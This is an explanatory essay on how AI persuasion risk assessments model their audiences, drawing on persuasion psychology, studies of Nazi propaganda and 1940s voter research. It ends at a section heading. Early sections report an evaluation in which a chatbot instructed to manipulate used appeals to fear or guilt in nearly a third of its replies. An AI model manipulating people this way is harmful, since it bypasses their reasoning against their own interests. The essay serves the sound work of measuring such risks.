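# How assessments of AI persuasion risk model the audience

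## What a persuasion risk assessment measures and what it assumes about the audience

A persuasion risk assessment estimates how far an AI system could change what people think or do, and how much harm would follow. AI developers run these assessments on their own models, and university researchers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run them too. Many are experiments in which some participants talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for a position, others do something else, and the researchers then compare the two groups. The result depends as much on the people who talk with the chatbot as on the chatbot itself, and every assessment makes some assumption about those people, often without stating it.

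### What counts as persuasion

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments with the systems behind today's chatbots, defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to move someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards an end the persuader has chosen. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system changes its users' beliefs. This definition doesn't require intent, because a system can convince people of things that nobody wanted it to. The paper's example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

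*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence and leaves the person free to reject it. The study counts the attempt to manipulate as "process harm", even if it fails. "Outcome harm" occurs only if the attempt works and the change goes against the person's own interests.

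An assessment that counts manipulative techniques can reach a different result from one that counts how many people changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues explicitly instructed one version of Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave another version only a hidden goal. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one such technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people's minds they changed.

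Other assessments do not separate persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) puts both in a single category and counts a significant shift of opinion as success in either. A conversation full of accurate facts would therefore get the same score as one full of lies if both shifted people's opinions equally. The definition also covers shifts in "human or model opinions", so the audience need not be human.

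The second choice is between measuring attitudes and measuring behaviour. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines an attitude as a person's general evaluation of themselves, other people, an object or an issue. Behaviour is what the person does, such as signing, donating or voting. Attitudes are much easier to measure because a researcher only has to ask, and for years most studies of AI persuasion measured attitudes in the hope that behaviour would follow.

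Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested that hope on 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to persuade them to support and sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral, the persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

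These correlations are uncertain because they are based on only fifteen and eight points, too few to rule out a true correlation of around 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. Stronger evidence comes from the strategy that told the chatbot to supply information about the issue. That strategy ranked among the best of the eight for attitudes and last for signatures.

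*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 percentage points on attitudes, and that its advantage carried over to donations of real money. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an AI system can beat a human at both changing minds and raising money even if the best script for the first task is a poor one for the second. So an attitude score may show that a system is persuasive in general, but it is a bad guide to which version of the system will get people to act.

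### The risk as a product

In its simplest form the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = N × p × h

All three terms depend on the audience. N is the number of people the message reaches, p is the chance that it persuades a person it reaches, and h is the harm done if that person is persuaded.

It enters N because people decide what to look at. Exposure means encountering the message and attending to it, and outside a laboratory most people can close the window. Experiments usually remove this choice through forced exposure, in which researchers assign participants to the message and usually pay them to take it in. Hackenburg and colleagues write of "captive attention" and warn that such engagement may be hard to scale outside a paid survey. Such an experiment can provide evidence about p but almost none about N.

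The second factor, p, depends on acceptance, which is whether a person who has received the message changes their view because of it. The political scientist John Zaller based a model of public opinion on this distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. The value of h also depends on the person, because the same change can be harmless to one person and ruinous to another. In one task set by Akbulut and colleagues, participants divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one while a chatbot argued for one of the two. With real savings, a push towards the risky fund would matter far more to a pensioner than to someone with forty working years ahead.

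The estimate of harm, h, also depends on whether a chatbot converts opponents or mobilises sympathisers, because these are different dangers. In the petition experiments, exploratory analyses suggested that the chatbots shifted attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and produced signatures mainly among people who did.

Because people differ on all three factors, the product ought to be a sum over groups:

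risk = Σ N<sub>g</sub> × p<sub>g</sub> × h<sub>g</sub>

with one term for each group g. Multiplying the three overall averages gives the same answer only if the factors are unrelated across groups, for instance if the people who are easiest to reach are no easier or harder to move than anyone else. That seems unlikely. People who open a political chatbot of their own accord probably follow politics already, and they may have firmer views than people who would never open one.

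Much writing about AI persuasion emphasizes the number of messages. *Can AI persuade us?* (Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan), for example, suggests that the main risk may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content more than in how persuasive any one message is. This is reasonable, since messages that each have only a small chance of persuading someone can still persuade many people if there are enough of them. But that chance has to stay above zero for the people the extra messages reach, and those may be the people who care least.

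### Passive and receptive audiences

In a passive-audience model, the effect depends on the message and its reach, not on who receives it. This makes p in the formula above a constant for each message. Few researchers would defend this as a theory of human beings, but anyone who takes one p from one experiment and multiplies it by a country's population is implicitly assuming it. Burtell and Woodside, writing when GPT-4 was new, came close to this model when they imagined an AI system that could "directly persuade millions of people at once" and so change mass opinion in a short time. Following the psychologist Carl Hovland, they list the audience's predispositions among the things that make persuasion work, but they leave them out when they discuss scale.

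The alternative makes p depend on receptivity, which is how ready a person is to be moved by a given message from a given source at a given time. Receptivity depends mainly on prior belief, motivation and source trust. Prior belief is what the person already thinks about the matter and how firmly. Motivation is the person's reasons to attend to the message, engage with it, accept it or resist it. Source trust is how competent and well-meaning the person thinks the communicator is.

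*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) is a simple illustration of how prior belief affects persuasion. People were given a message that contradicted their views. Those who could recall relevant information moved little, apparently because they used it to criticise the message, while those who could recall little moved more. The value of p for the same message therefore depended on what people already had in memory.

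The best-known attempt to fit these influences together is the elaboration likelihood model of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. By "elaboration" they mean careful thought about the arguments in a message. They assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but don't have time to examine every message. So people weigh the arguments when they are both motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Petty and Cacioppo call the first way the central route and the second the peripheral route, though the two are ends of a continuum. They argue that attitudes formed through the central route last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better.

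Chaiken (1980) had already found a pattern of this kind. People with a stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and it made no difference whether they liked the speaker. A likable speaker changed the opinions of people without a stake, but extra arguments did not. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) pointed out a weakness in this evidence in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. The number of arguments can itself be a cue, because a listener who has understood nothing may still notice that there were many.

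The researchers then kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. At the University of Missouri, 145 students listened to a recording which proposed that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some heard statistics and other evidence, while others heard quotations, opinions and anecdotes. The researchers attributed the proposal either to a class at a local high school or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. They told half the students that the change might come the following year, and the other half that it would come in ten years, after they had all left. The quality of the arguments made more difference to the students whom the exam might affect, while the source's expertise made a significant difference only to the other group. The result for expertise only just passes the usual test of statistical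 significance, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with Chaiken's.

In this model, prior belief affects persuasion in more than one way. O'Keefe explains in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* that knowledge of a topic makes people better able to examine a message, while their initial attitude inclines them to judge it favorably or unfavorably. Weak arguments are therefore unlikely to persuade a well-informed opponent, but strong ones still may.

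The model has its critics. O'Keefe grants that it is "not without flaw" and notes a rival version in which argument and cues can add to each other, where Petty and Cacioppo expect one to gain influence as the other loses it. Kerr, Schultz and colleagues, in *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*, questioned its relevance to digital advertising after a replication analysis. The petition experiments are awkward for it as well, at least on the surface. The chatbots from which people said they had learned most changed attitudes most, which looks like the central route, yet they won no more signatures than the others. (The model's claim concerns how well a person's attitude predicts that person's later conduct, so a comparison between chatbots on the same day is not a direct test.)

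Even so, the model shows that any AI persuasion score is ambiguous. A long, fluent reply full of figures might move one reader who weighs the figures and another who only notices that there are many of them, since, as Hinds and colleagues note, people tend to take fluency and detail as signs of expertise. An opinion scale filled in straight after the conversation would record the same shift for both readers, but if Petty and Cacioppo are right, the second reader's new opinion is more likely to fade.

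### How to read an effect size

Most experiments report an average treatment effect, which is the mean difference in outcome between people randomly assigned to receive the message and people assigned to receive something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the researchers can attribute the difference to the message. The size of the effect also depends on what the comparison group receives. Akbulut and colleagues compared their chatbots with flip cards that also favoured one side. The cards were unusually persuasive on health questions, which may partly explain why AI looked weakest there.

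If the outcome is yes or no, the effect is given in percentage points. A rise of 19.7 percentage points in petition signing means about 20 extra signers for every 100 people who had the conversation. This is a net figure, so the result would be the same if the chatbot won over 25 people and put off five who would otherwise have signed. Researchers often use "percentage points" for attitudes too, to mean points on a scale from 0 to 100. A six-point shift on such a scale could come from everyone moving a little, so it does not mean that six people in a hundred changed sides.

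Other studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around their mean and give studies with different scales a common unit. Hackenburg and colleagues report a rise of 0.15 standardised units in support for the petition in their second experiment. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.15 would be three points. This unit also depends on the audience, because the same three points are a larger standardised effect in a sample whose members mostly agree with one another.

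Now suppose that a conversation raises petition signing by 10 percentage points in one group of people and by 0 in another. A researcher who recruits equal numbers of each will find an average effect of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points.

But if the first group is only a tenth of the population, the average effect there is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 point.

The experiment was sound and its average was correct, but someone then used 5 as the value of p for a population in which it was 1. For a million people reached, that mistake raises the estimate of extra signatures from 10,000 to 50,000.

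A study can report an average without treating its audience as passive, since an average of 5 can include a group that nothing would persuade. But the average applies to another audience only if that audience resembles the sample in the ways that affect receptivity. If a study reports its effects by group, others can reweight them for a different population, as in the calculation above. The usual groups are age, sex and education, because population figures for them are easy to find. In the petition experiments, the division that mattered was whether people already supported the cause, which no census records.

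Nationality seems to matter too. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only five of 14. These results are a good reason not to assume that a British finding holds in India, but they are weaker evidence about receptivity to AI than they appear, because the comparisons pooled participants across experimental conditions. Part of the gap may come from how readily people in each country sign petitions or use the ends of a scale, regardless of who or what tried to persuade them.

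## Nazi propaganda and the rhetoric scholarship on mass influence

Nazi Germany is the case people cite most often to show that propaganda can move a whole population. The Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and more than 37% in July 1932, while Adolf Hitler campaigned far harder than his rivals. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. The authorities evidently feared his speeches, since Bavaria banned him from speaking in public for two years from March 1925, and Prussia, Saxony and several other states did the same. The historian Ian Kershaw, whom Selb and Munzert quote, observed that later studies of Nazi propaganda have generally assumed it succeeded.

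Hitler's view of the audience was close to a passive-audience model. He wrote in *Mein Kampf* (mid-1920s) that the masses understand little and forget quickly, so propaganda should keep repeating a few points. But he wasn't consistent. He also recommended evening meetings because he thought people resisted another person's will less then, which makes the effect depend on the listener's state.

Scholars of rhetoric, the study of how speakers and writers persuade, have mostly thought that an audience contributes much to its own persuasion. They came to this view by reading speeches and rarely measured anything. Economists and political scientists have since compared radio coverage and Hitler's itinerary with German election returns, and their results provide a partial test of this view.

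### What the hearer contributes

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* defines rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in a given case. Aristotle held that a statement is persuasive because it persuades somebody, but that no theory can deal with each individual. He compared rhetoric to medicine, which studies what will cure patients of a certain class rather than what will cure Socrates. Rhetoric likewise studies what seems probable to people of a certain type. This approach would give each group its own value of p in the risk formula.

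In Aristotle's theory, the audience has its largest role in the enthymeme, which he calls a rhetorical syllogism. A syllogism is an argument whose conclusion follows from its premises. An enthymeme often leaves out a premise that everyone knows, and the hearer adds it. Aristotle explains that to show that Dorieus has won a crown, a speaker need only say that he has won at the Olympic games, because the audience already knows that the prize there is a crown.

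The omission saves time, but the argument then works only on people who can supply the missing premise. A foreigner who knew nothing of the games would learn that Dorieus had won something, but not that he had received a crown. A Nazi newspaper could likewise attack a shopkeeper merely by reporting that he was Jewish, but the report would count against him only with readers who already held a hostile belief about Jews.

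Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca built a general theory of argument around the audience in *The New Rhetoric* (1958). They define an audience as the people whom a speaker wants to influence, and they argue that the speaker has to start from what those people already accept, including facts, values and views about which values matter more. The speaker then tries to transfer the audience's agreement from these starting points to the conclusion. They even treat begging the question, which logic textbooks usually describe as circular reasoning, as a mistake about the audience, in which the speaker takes for granted something that the hearers reject. On this view, the same argument can beg the question for one audience but be a good argument for another.

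Aristotle also thought that motivation matters. He argued that members of a political assembly can guard against irrelevant appeals because they are deciding about their own vital interests. Jurors decide about other people's affairs, and he complained that they listen for their own satisfaction and surrender to the speakers. Argument quality likewise had more influence on the Missouri students whom the exam might affect.

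Aristotle called the speaker's character almost the most effective means of persuasion, but he wanted credibility to come from the speech itself, not from what people thought of the speaker beforehand. Researchers now usually include that earlier reputation when they measure source trust. For example, a German who went to a rally in 1932 would already have had an opinion of Hitler.

Rhetorical theory also addresses who counts as the audience. Aristotle classified speeches by their listeners: an assembly member judges the future, a juror judges the past, and an observer judges the orator's skill. *The Rhetorical Situation* (Bitzer, 1968) defines the audience more narrowly, as only those people whom discourse can influence and who can help bring about the change the speaker wants.

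By Bitzer's definition, the audience for Nazi propaganda in Germany changed in 1933. Before then it consisted of people who could vote. Under the dictatorship a vote decided nothing, but someone who could report a Jewish neighbour to the authorities could still do terrible harm. The definition corresponds to two terms in the risk formula. If discourse can't influence a person, p is zero, and if the person can't act on what they come to believe, h is likely to be small.

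### Why Hitler found listeners

The American critic Kenneth Burke reviewed *Mein Kampf* in 1939 in *The Rhetoric of Hitler's "Battle"*. He wanted to identify what the book offered its readers so that Americans could recognise the same thing at home. He concluded that it mainly offered a common enemy. People who can agree on nothing else can still unite against a foe, and Hitler gave people with many different grievances the same one, the Jews. A shopkeeper who had lost his savings and a veteran who couldn't accept the defeat of 1918 could both blame them. Burke called this a noneconomic explanation of economic troubles. He also thought Hitler had borrowed from religion the idea of a scapegoat that carries away the nation's faults, after which the nation is born again.

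Burke later generalised the idea in *A Rhetoric of Motives* (1950). He argued that persuasion works through identification, in which the speaker shows hearers that his ways and interests are also theirs. A speaker therefore needs to know what the hearers already care about. However, Burke's evidence was the text of *Mein Kampf*. He could show what the book offered, but he had to infer that readers accepted it, and he could not tell how many had read it because they already agreed.

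In *Propaganda* (1962), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that a call to action fails unless a slower kind of influence has prepared people for it. This preparation, which he called pre-propaganda, has no definite political aim. It builds habits of response and shared myths, for instance about the nation or the race, until people are ready to act when asked. But Ellul denied that propagandists can create a movement out of nothing, and argued that they have to begin with feelings and needs people already have.

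Patricia Roberts-Miller, an American scholar of rhetoric, puts even less emphasis on the speaker. In *Demagoguery and Democracy* (2017), she describes demagoguery as a way of arguing that reduces political questions to who belongs to "us" and how "we" should punish "them". In her account, demagogues succeed because many people already argue this way and consider it normal. One of her examples is Earl Warren, who as attorney general of California in 1942 supported removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. He told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage so far was an ominous sign. Few people think of Warren as a demagogue, and he later became a liberal chief justice. Roberts-Miller argues that respectable people could accept such a weak argument because its premise was already accepted in their culture.

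Claims about a culture are hard to test. Explaining a demagogue's success by the culture's readiness for demagoguery is circular if that success is the only evidence of readiness. A proper test needs a measure of the audience from before the message arrived, which the study of German radio has.

### Radio before and after January 1933

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, asked whether Nazi support developed differently in places that could receive radio. According to Selb and Munzert, the team estimated local exposure by predicting how radio signals weakened across the country. People had little control over how well a signal reached their town, so differences between places with good and bad reception are better evidence of what the broadcasts did than differences between listeners and non-listeners. People who bought a radio in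 1930 probably differed from their neighbours in income and politics.

Adena and colleagues found that before 1933, when the Weimar government controlled political news on the radio and used it to support itself, Nazi popularity grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations began to carry Nazi propaganda, and by the election of 5 March the effect of radio had reversed. They also found that radio helped the party recruit members while it consolidated the dictatorship.

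A passive-audience model would also predict that the effect reverses when the message does, so these findings don't count against it. The source changed too, since a government led by Hitler now controlled the radio. The reversal therefore can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of its source. The findings do count against the idea that radio as a technology favoured extremists, because broadcasts from the same transmitters had held the Nazis back when somebody else wrote the news.

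The later results are much harder to explain with a passive model of the audience. Once the Nazis were in power, radio propaganda increased antisemitic acts and led ordinary Germans to denounce Jews to the authorities. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, but where antisemitism had historically been low, exposure to the broadcasts went with fewer such acts.

Negative effects matter for risk estimates because p can fall below zero for some groups. If a broadcast causes ten extra denunciations in one town and prevents four in another, the average is three extra denunciations per town. That average is less than a third of the increase in the first town, and it hides the decrease in the second.

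This is roughly what Aristotle and Perelman would have expected. The broadcasts could build on the premise about Jews where people already held it, and may have offended people who rejected it. But the data are far from establishing that explanation, because they describe places and don't record what individual listeners thought. Towns with a long history of antisemitism may also have had police who welcomed denunciations, or fewer residents willing to protect their Jewish neighbours.

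The broadcasts may also have changed different beliefs in different people. Some people who denounced a neighbour may have come to hate Jews because of the radio. Others may have hated them for years and learned from the radio that the state would now reward them for acting on that hatred. Both groups did the same harm, so an estimate of harm can count them together, but an estimate of how far propaganda changes attitudes has to separate them, because the second group changed their beliefs about what was safe rather than about Jews.

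### Hitler's speeches and the vote

Selb and Munzert chose to study Hitler's speeches because they seemed most likely to show strong campaign effects. Paul Lazarsfeld had found that campaigning had little effect on voters in Ohio in 1940, but American presidential campaigns were fairly evenly matched. Hitler had no comparable opponent on the campaign trail. He also had loudspeakers, a reputation as an orator and, from April 1932, a chartered aeroplane.

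The main problem was that Hitler didn't choose his venues at random. He tended to visit populous places and, once he had the aeroplane, places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert estimated how likely he was to visit each of about 1,000 counties and towns, using these and other features, including the previous Nazi vote and visits by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. They then paired each place within ten kilometres of a speech with one that had been about as likely to get a speech but hadn't. They left out the immediate neighbours of visited places, since people there might have travelled to the rally or heard about it from friends.

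For each pair they compared the change in the vote from one election to the next, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that the Nazi vote rose from 5% to 20% of eligible voters in a county that Hitler visited, and from 5% to 19% in its pair. The estimated effect of the visit is then

(20 − 5) − (19 − 5) = 1 point.

The 14 points that both counties gained cannot be due to the visit, because one of them never had a visit.

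Most of the real estimates lay within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. Between the elections of 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazi Party made its greatest gains, the estimated effect of a visit by Hitler on its vote was negative. Neither the number of visits nor the size of the audience, from fewer than 5,000 people to more than 20,000, made a systematic difference.

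The largest effect in any of the parliamentary elections was on turnout, which fell by 2.4 percentage points between 1928 and 1930 in visited places relative to their pairs. The drop apparently came at the expense of the Communists, while the Nazi share of eligible voters stayed the same. Selb and Munzert suspect intimidation, since violence against opponents often accompanied Nazi events. If so, a rally could change an election result without persuading anyone.

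These numbers are for whole counties, and a small effect on a county is compatible with a fairly large effect on the people who attended. The average event drew about 15,000 people. In a county with 100,000 eligible voters, one percentage point is 1,000 votes. If everyone at the rally was a local voter, that would be nearly 7% of the audience. Anyone testing a chatbot would take an effect of that size seriously. But if speeches regularly had such an effect, most estimates should have been above zero, and they weren't.

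The comparison also misses anything that raised the Nazi vote everywhere. If a speech in Hamburg impressed newspaper readers across Germany, it raised support in visited and unvisited counties alike, so comparing the two would not detect that effect. Selb and Munzert consider this unlikely to have mattered much, because Germany had many local newspapers, most of the media were hostile to Hitler, and the party's own national paper had a small circulation. They also point out that they measured what Hitler's visits added to the rest of the campaign, including the local party speakers, posters and marches that went on with or without him.

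Only one election, the presidential run-off of April 1932, showed a significant gain for Hitler in the areas where he held rallies. President Hindenburg had restricted the campaign to the last six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country to make 21 appearances. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*, the gain was one to two percentage points. This was far too little to win, since he had trailed by more than 19 points in the first round.

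Selb and Munzert attribute the party's rise to conditions such as mass unemployment, weak support for democracy and voters' detachment from the established parties. In a Hertie School press release, they said these conditions mattered more than Hitler's charisma as a speaker. The rhetoricians would probably agree, since Burke thought Hitler's readers brought unemployment and resentment to the book. But the study estimated only the effect of speeches, and relied on other people's research for the effects of unemployment and the other conditions.

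The near-zero average doesn't settle how the audience responded. The speeches may have moved nobody, or they may have attracted some voters and repelled others, or most of the crowd may have come because they already supported Hitler. The figures would also fit a model in which the audience was passive and the message was weak. They do rule out, with some confidence, the popular story that towns changed their vote because Hitler spoke there.

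### Audiences made by earlier messages

Earlier messages may have created the receptivity that the discussion so far has treated as something people bring to a message. If so, a study that finds propaganda effective only among receptive people may be attributing to the audience what was partly an effect of previous propaganda.

Rhetoric scholars had a version of this dispute soon after Bitzer's article appeared. Bitzer held that situations produce speech, as the crisis of 1940 produced Churchill's address on Dunkirk. Richard Vatz replied in *The Myth of the Rhetorical Situation* (1973) that speakers create the situation themselves by choosing which events to treat as urgent.

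Maurice Charland's *Constitutive Rhetoric* (1987) extended the argument to the audience. Charland calls rhetoric constitutive when it creates the audience it seems only to address, and his example is the movement for an independent Quebec. French speakers in the province had long called themselves French Canadians. In the late 1960s, supporters of sovereignty began to address them as "Québécois", a people with its own territory and a history going back to New France. Charland examined how a 1979 government white paper told that history as the story of a single people whose struggle for self-government was unfinished. Anyone who accepted the name was already part of that story, and sovereignty was its natural ending. On this account, much of the persuasion happens before anyone argues for sovereignty, because the case makes sense only to people who think of themselves as Québécois.

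Charland, like Burke, uses texts as evidence. The referendum of May 1980 suggests some caution, since about 60% of voters refused to let the government negotiate sovereignty, and many of them presumably called themselves Québécois. A new identity may make people open to an argument without making them accept it. The name also could not have spread if French speakers in Quebec had had nothing in common before it, so constitutive rhetoric too needs an audience that is already somewhat receptive.

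Ellul thought that propaganda depends on existing feelings, but also that what he called pre-propaganda shapes the feelings later propaganda uses. For this reason, he distrusted attempts to measure the effect of one message at a time. He saw a single speech as a small part of a continuous process, and thought that isolating it removes most of what makes it work. This could be true, but it also lets defenders of the theory dismiss almost any disappointing result.

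Selb and Munzert's study of Hitler's speeches tests a small part of Ellul's claim. Its method assumes nearly the opposite, that Hitler's earlier visits to a place did not change how people there responded to a later one (statisticians call this causal transience). Selb and Munzert checked the assumption by repeating their analysis without the places Hitler had visited in the preceding election period. The estimates became less precise but otherwise changed little, so there is no sign that his earlier speeches had prepared these audiences.

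The check left out the run-off of April 1932 because Hitler had already spoken at all but one of the 21 venues, which left almost no new audiences to compare. This was also the only election in which his speeches clearly gained votes, so Ellul could cite the repeat visits as support. But the campaign was also unusually short and one-sided, and Selb and Munzert prefer that explanation. With only one election, there is no way to separate the two.

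Selb and Munzert matched places partly on their previous Nazi vote, which makes the comparison fairer if that vote reflects local conditions. But if earlier propaganda had raised that vote, matching also removes part of propaganda's effect from the estimate. The same happens whenever a researcher controls for prior belief in an audience that has been hearing the message for years.

Better evidence that propaganda can make people receptive comes from the dictatorship, when the Nazis controlled schools and youth organisations as well as the media. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2015) uses surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans of different ages. People who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. Extreme views were two to three times as common among them as in the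 population as a whole.

Birth years aren't randomly assigned, and children of the 1930s also grew up with war and defeat. But the increase was greatest among people from districts where antisemitic parties had done well before 1914, and it's not obvious why the war alone would have had that effect. The result supports both sides of the argument, because years of indoctrination seem to have made people more receptive to antisemitism, especially where their grandparents' generation had already been receptive.

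### Letting receptivity change in a risk model

The formula Σ N<sub>g</sub> × p<sub>g</sub> × h<sub>g</sub> allows p to differ between groups but not over time. To represent what Ellul describes, a model needs a rule for how today's messages change tomorrow's p. A simple version is

p<sub>g,t+1</sub> = p<sub>g,t</sub> + a<sub>g</sub>x<sub>g,t</sub> − d<sub>g</sub>(p<sub>g,t</sub> − p<sub>g,0</sub>).

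Here p<sub>g,t</sub> is the chance that a message persuades a member of group g in period t, and p<sub>g,0</sub> is that chance before the campaign began. The share of the group that the campaign reaches in that period is x<sub>g,t</sub>, a<sub>g</sub> is how much that contact raises the group's receptivity to the next message, and d<sub>g</sub> is the fraction of the accumulated gain that fades before the next period. Setting a<sub>g</sub> to zero gives the fixed p of the earlier formula. A negative a<sub>g</sub> would represent a group that becomes more resistant with each contact.

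Suppose a campaign sends the same million people one message a month for a year, and the first message persuades 0.5% of them. If receptivity never changes, the campaign persuades 12 × 5,000 = 60,000 people. This calculation ignores the fact that a person can be persuaded only once. Now suppose each message also raises the persuasion rate for the next one by 0.1 percentage points. If none of this increase fades, the rate reaches 1.6% by the twelfth message, and the total for the year is 126,000. If half of the accumulated increase fades each month, the total is about 80,000.

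An experiment that measured only the first message would give an accurate result of 0.5% for that message in all three cases, but an estimate for the year based on that result could be less than half the true figure.

To estimate a<sub>g</sub>, researchers would have to vary the preparation as well as the message. They could randomly assign people to receive nothing, only the preparatory material, only the message, or both. Suppose support for some policy ends up at 20%, 21%, 22% and 27% in these four groups, respectively. The message adds two points among unprepared people (22 − 20) and six among prepared people (27 − 21). The four-point difference is receptivity that the preparation produced. The preparation alone moved support by only one point, so testing it without the message would have made it look nearly harmless. Researchers could use the same design to study repeated exposure to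 a chatbot, with the early conversations as the preparation.

The German studies don't supply a value for a<sub>g</sub>. The radio study shows that the effect of propaganda depended on attitudes formed long before the broadcasts, and the surveys suggest that twelve years of indoctrination could change such attitudes for life. Neither measures how quickly receptivity builds up from one message to the next. The dictatorship also banned rival parties and newspapers, so the findings may be a poor guide to how propaganda affects people who can hear the other side.

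Charland's argument would require a bigger change to the model, because the groups he describes don't stay the same. Someone who starts to think of herself as Québécois has moved into a group that has its own p and hardly existed under that name ten years earlier. An analyst could handle this by estimating how many people move between groups in each period, but would first have to know which groups were going to exist.

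The change could affect h as well. Akbulut and colleagues count an outcome as harmful when it goes against the person's own interests. If a long campaign also changes what people think their interests are, asking them afterwards could miss the harm. An assessor would have to record people's interests before the campaign starts, or judge the harm by a standard that doesn't depend on what they say, such as money lost or injuries to other people.

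## How American studies of voters and soldiers changed the picture of the audience

The German radio and election data describe towns and counties, so they can't show which individuals changed their minds. In 1940 American researchers began to follow individuals, first voters in Ohio and then soldiers in wartime training camps. Textbooks usually present the results as refuting an older theory that the mass media had enormous power over a helpless public.

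### The hypodermic needle and its doubtful history

The older theory, known as the "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet", is a passive-audience model. It holds that a message works like an injection, and that everyone who receives it reacts in much the same way. Macmillan's *Early Theories of Media Effects*, a textbook chapter, traces the theory to the 1920s and 1930s, when many intellectuals worried about the popularity of film and radio. Some social scientists who had fled Germany had watched Hitler use both, and they feared that American audiences were vulnerable too.

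It is unclear whether any researcher held the theory. Krcmar, Ewoldsen and Koerner, in *Political Communication*, note that most of the writers credited with it never explicitly argued for it. One of them, the political scientist Harold Lasswell, wrote a book on First World War propaganda in 1927 but used neither name. According to Media Studies, a teaching site, Wilbur Schramm wrote of a "Bullet Theory" in 1971 but rejected the idea behind it, and George Gerbner insisted in 1983 that "no responsible communications researcher ever advanced a theory of helpless receivers". EBSCO's *Hypodermic Needle Theory* reports that some scholars consider it a straw man set up by later researchers.

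The straw-man charge seems right about the label, but some early psychologists came close to the idea. In 1898 Boris Sidis defined suggestion as a process in which a person accepts an idea uncritically and carries it out almost automatically, and William McDougall gave a similar definition in 1909. But someone can believe that suggestion exists without believing that every newspaper article works that way. If few people ever held the full theory, the studies of the 1940s overturned less than textbooks claim. Their main contribution was to measure people before and after a message.

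### Erie County, 1940

Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet published the Ohio study as *The People's Choice* (1944). Their interviewers questioned about 600 residents of Erie County every month from May to November 1940, while Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term against Wendell Willkie. This method, called a panel, interviews the same people repeatedly and reveals changes that separate polls miss. If 5% of voters move from Roosevelt to Willkie and another 5% move the other way, two polls of different people will show no change.

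The researchers compared people's voting intentions in May and October. They also considered each person's predisposition, which they estimated from income, religion and whether the person lived in town or country. They classed 53% as reinforcement, meaning that these people already had a preference and kept it. Another 14% were activation, in which undecided people chose the party that their background predicted. Only 8% converted to the other side. Another 16% showed no effect, and the remaining 9% had wavered or returned to the party they started with.

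Exposure helps explain why the campaign converted so few voters. The people who read and heard the most about it were mainly interested voters who had already decided, while the undecided paid the least attention. In terms of the risk formula, N was largest in the groups where p was probably smallest. Many voters also heard about the campaign from friends and relatives, and the researchers suggested that ideas often pass from the media to a few attentive "opinion leaders" and then to everyone else.

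"Reinforcement" implies more than the panel recorded, which was only that people hadn't changed. Someone who preferred Roosevelt in both May and October may have needed the campaign to keep her loyal, or may have ignored it completely. There was no way to tell which, because the study had no comparison group that the campaign didn't reach. The two campaigns may also have had strong but opposite effects on the same voter, which cancelled out and left no visible change.

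The foreword to *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983) also notes that several of the findings date from before television, when the great majority of voters identified strongly with a party. *Activation, Conversion, or Reinforcement?* (Dilliplane, 2014) applied the same three categories to panel data from the 2008 presidential election and found that partisan news did more than reinforce existing preferences.

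### Films and radio programmes for soldiers

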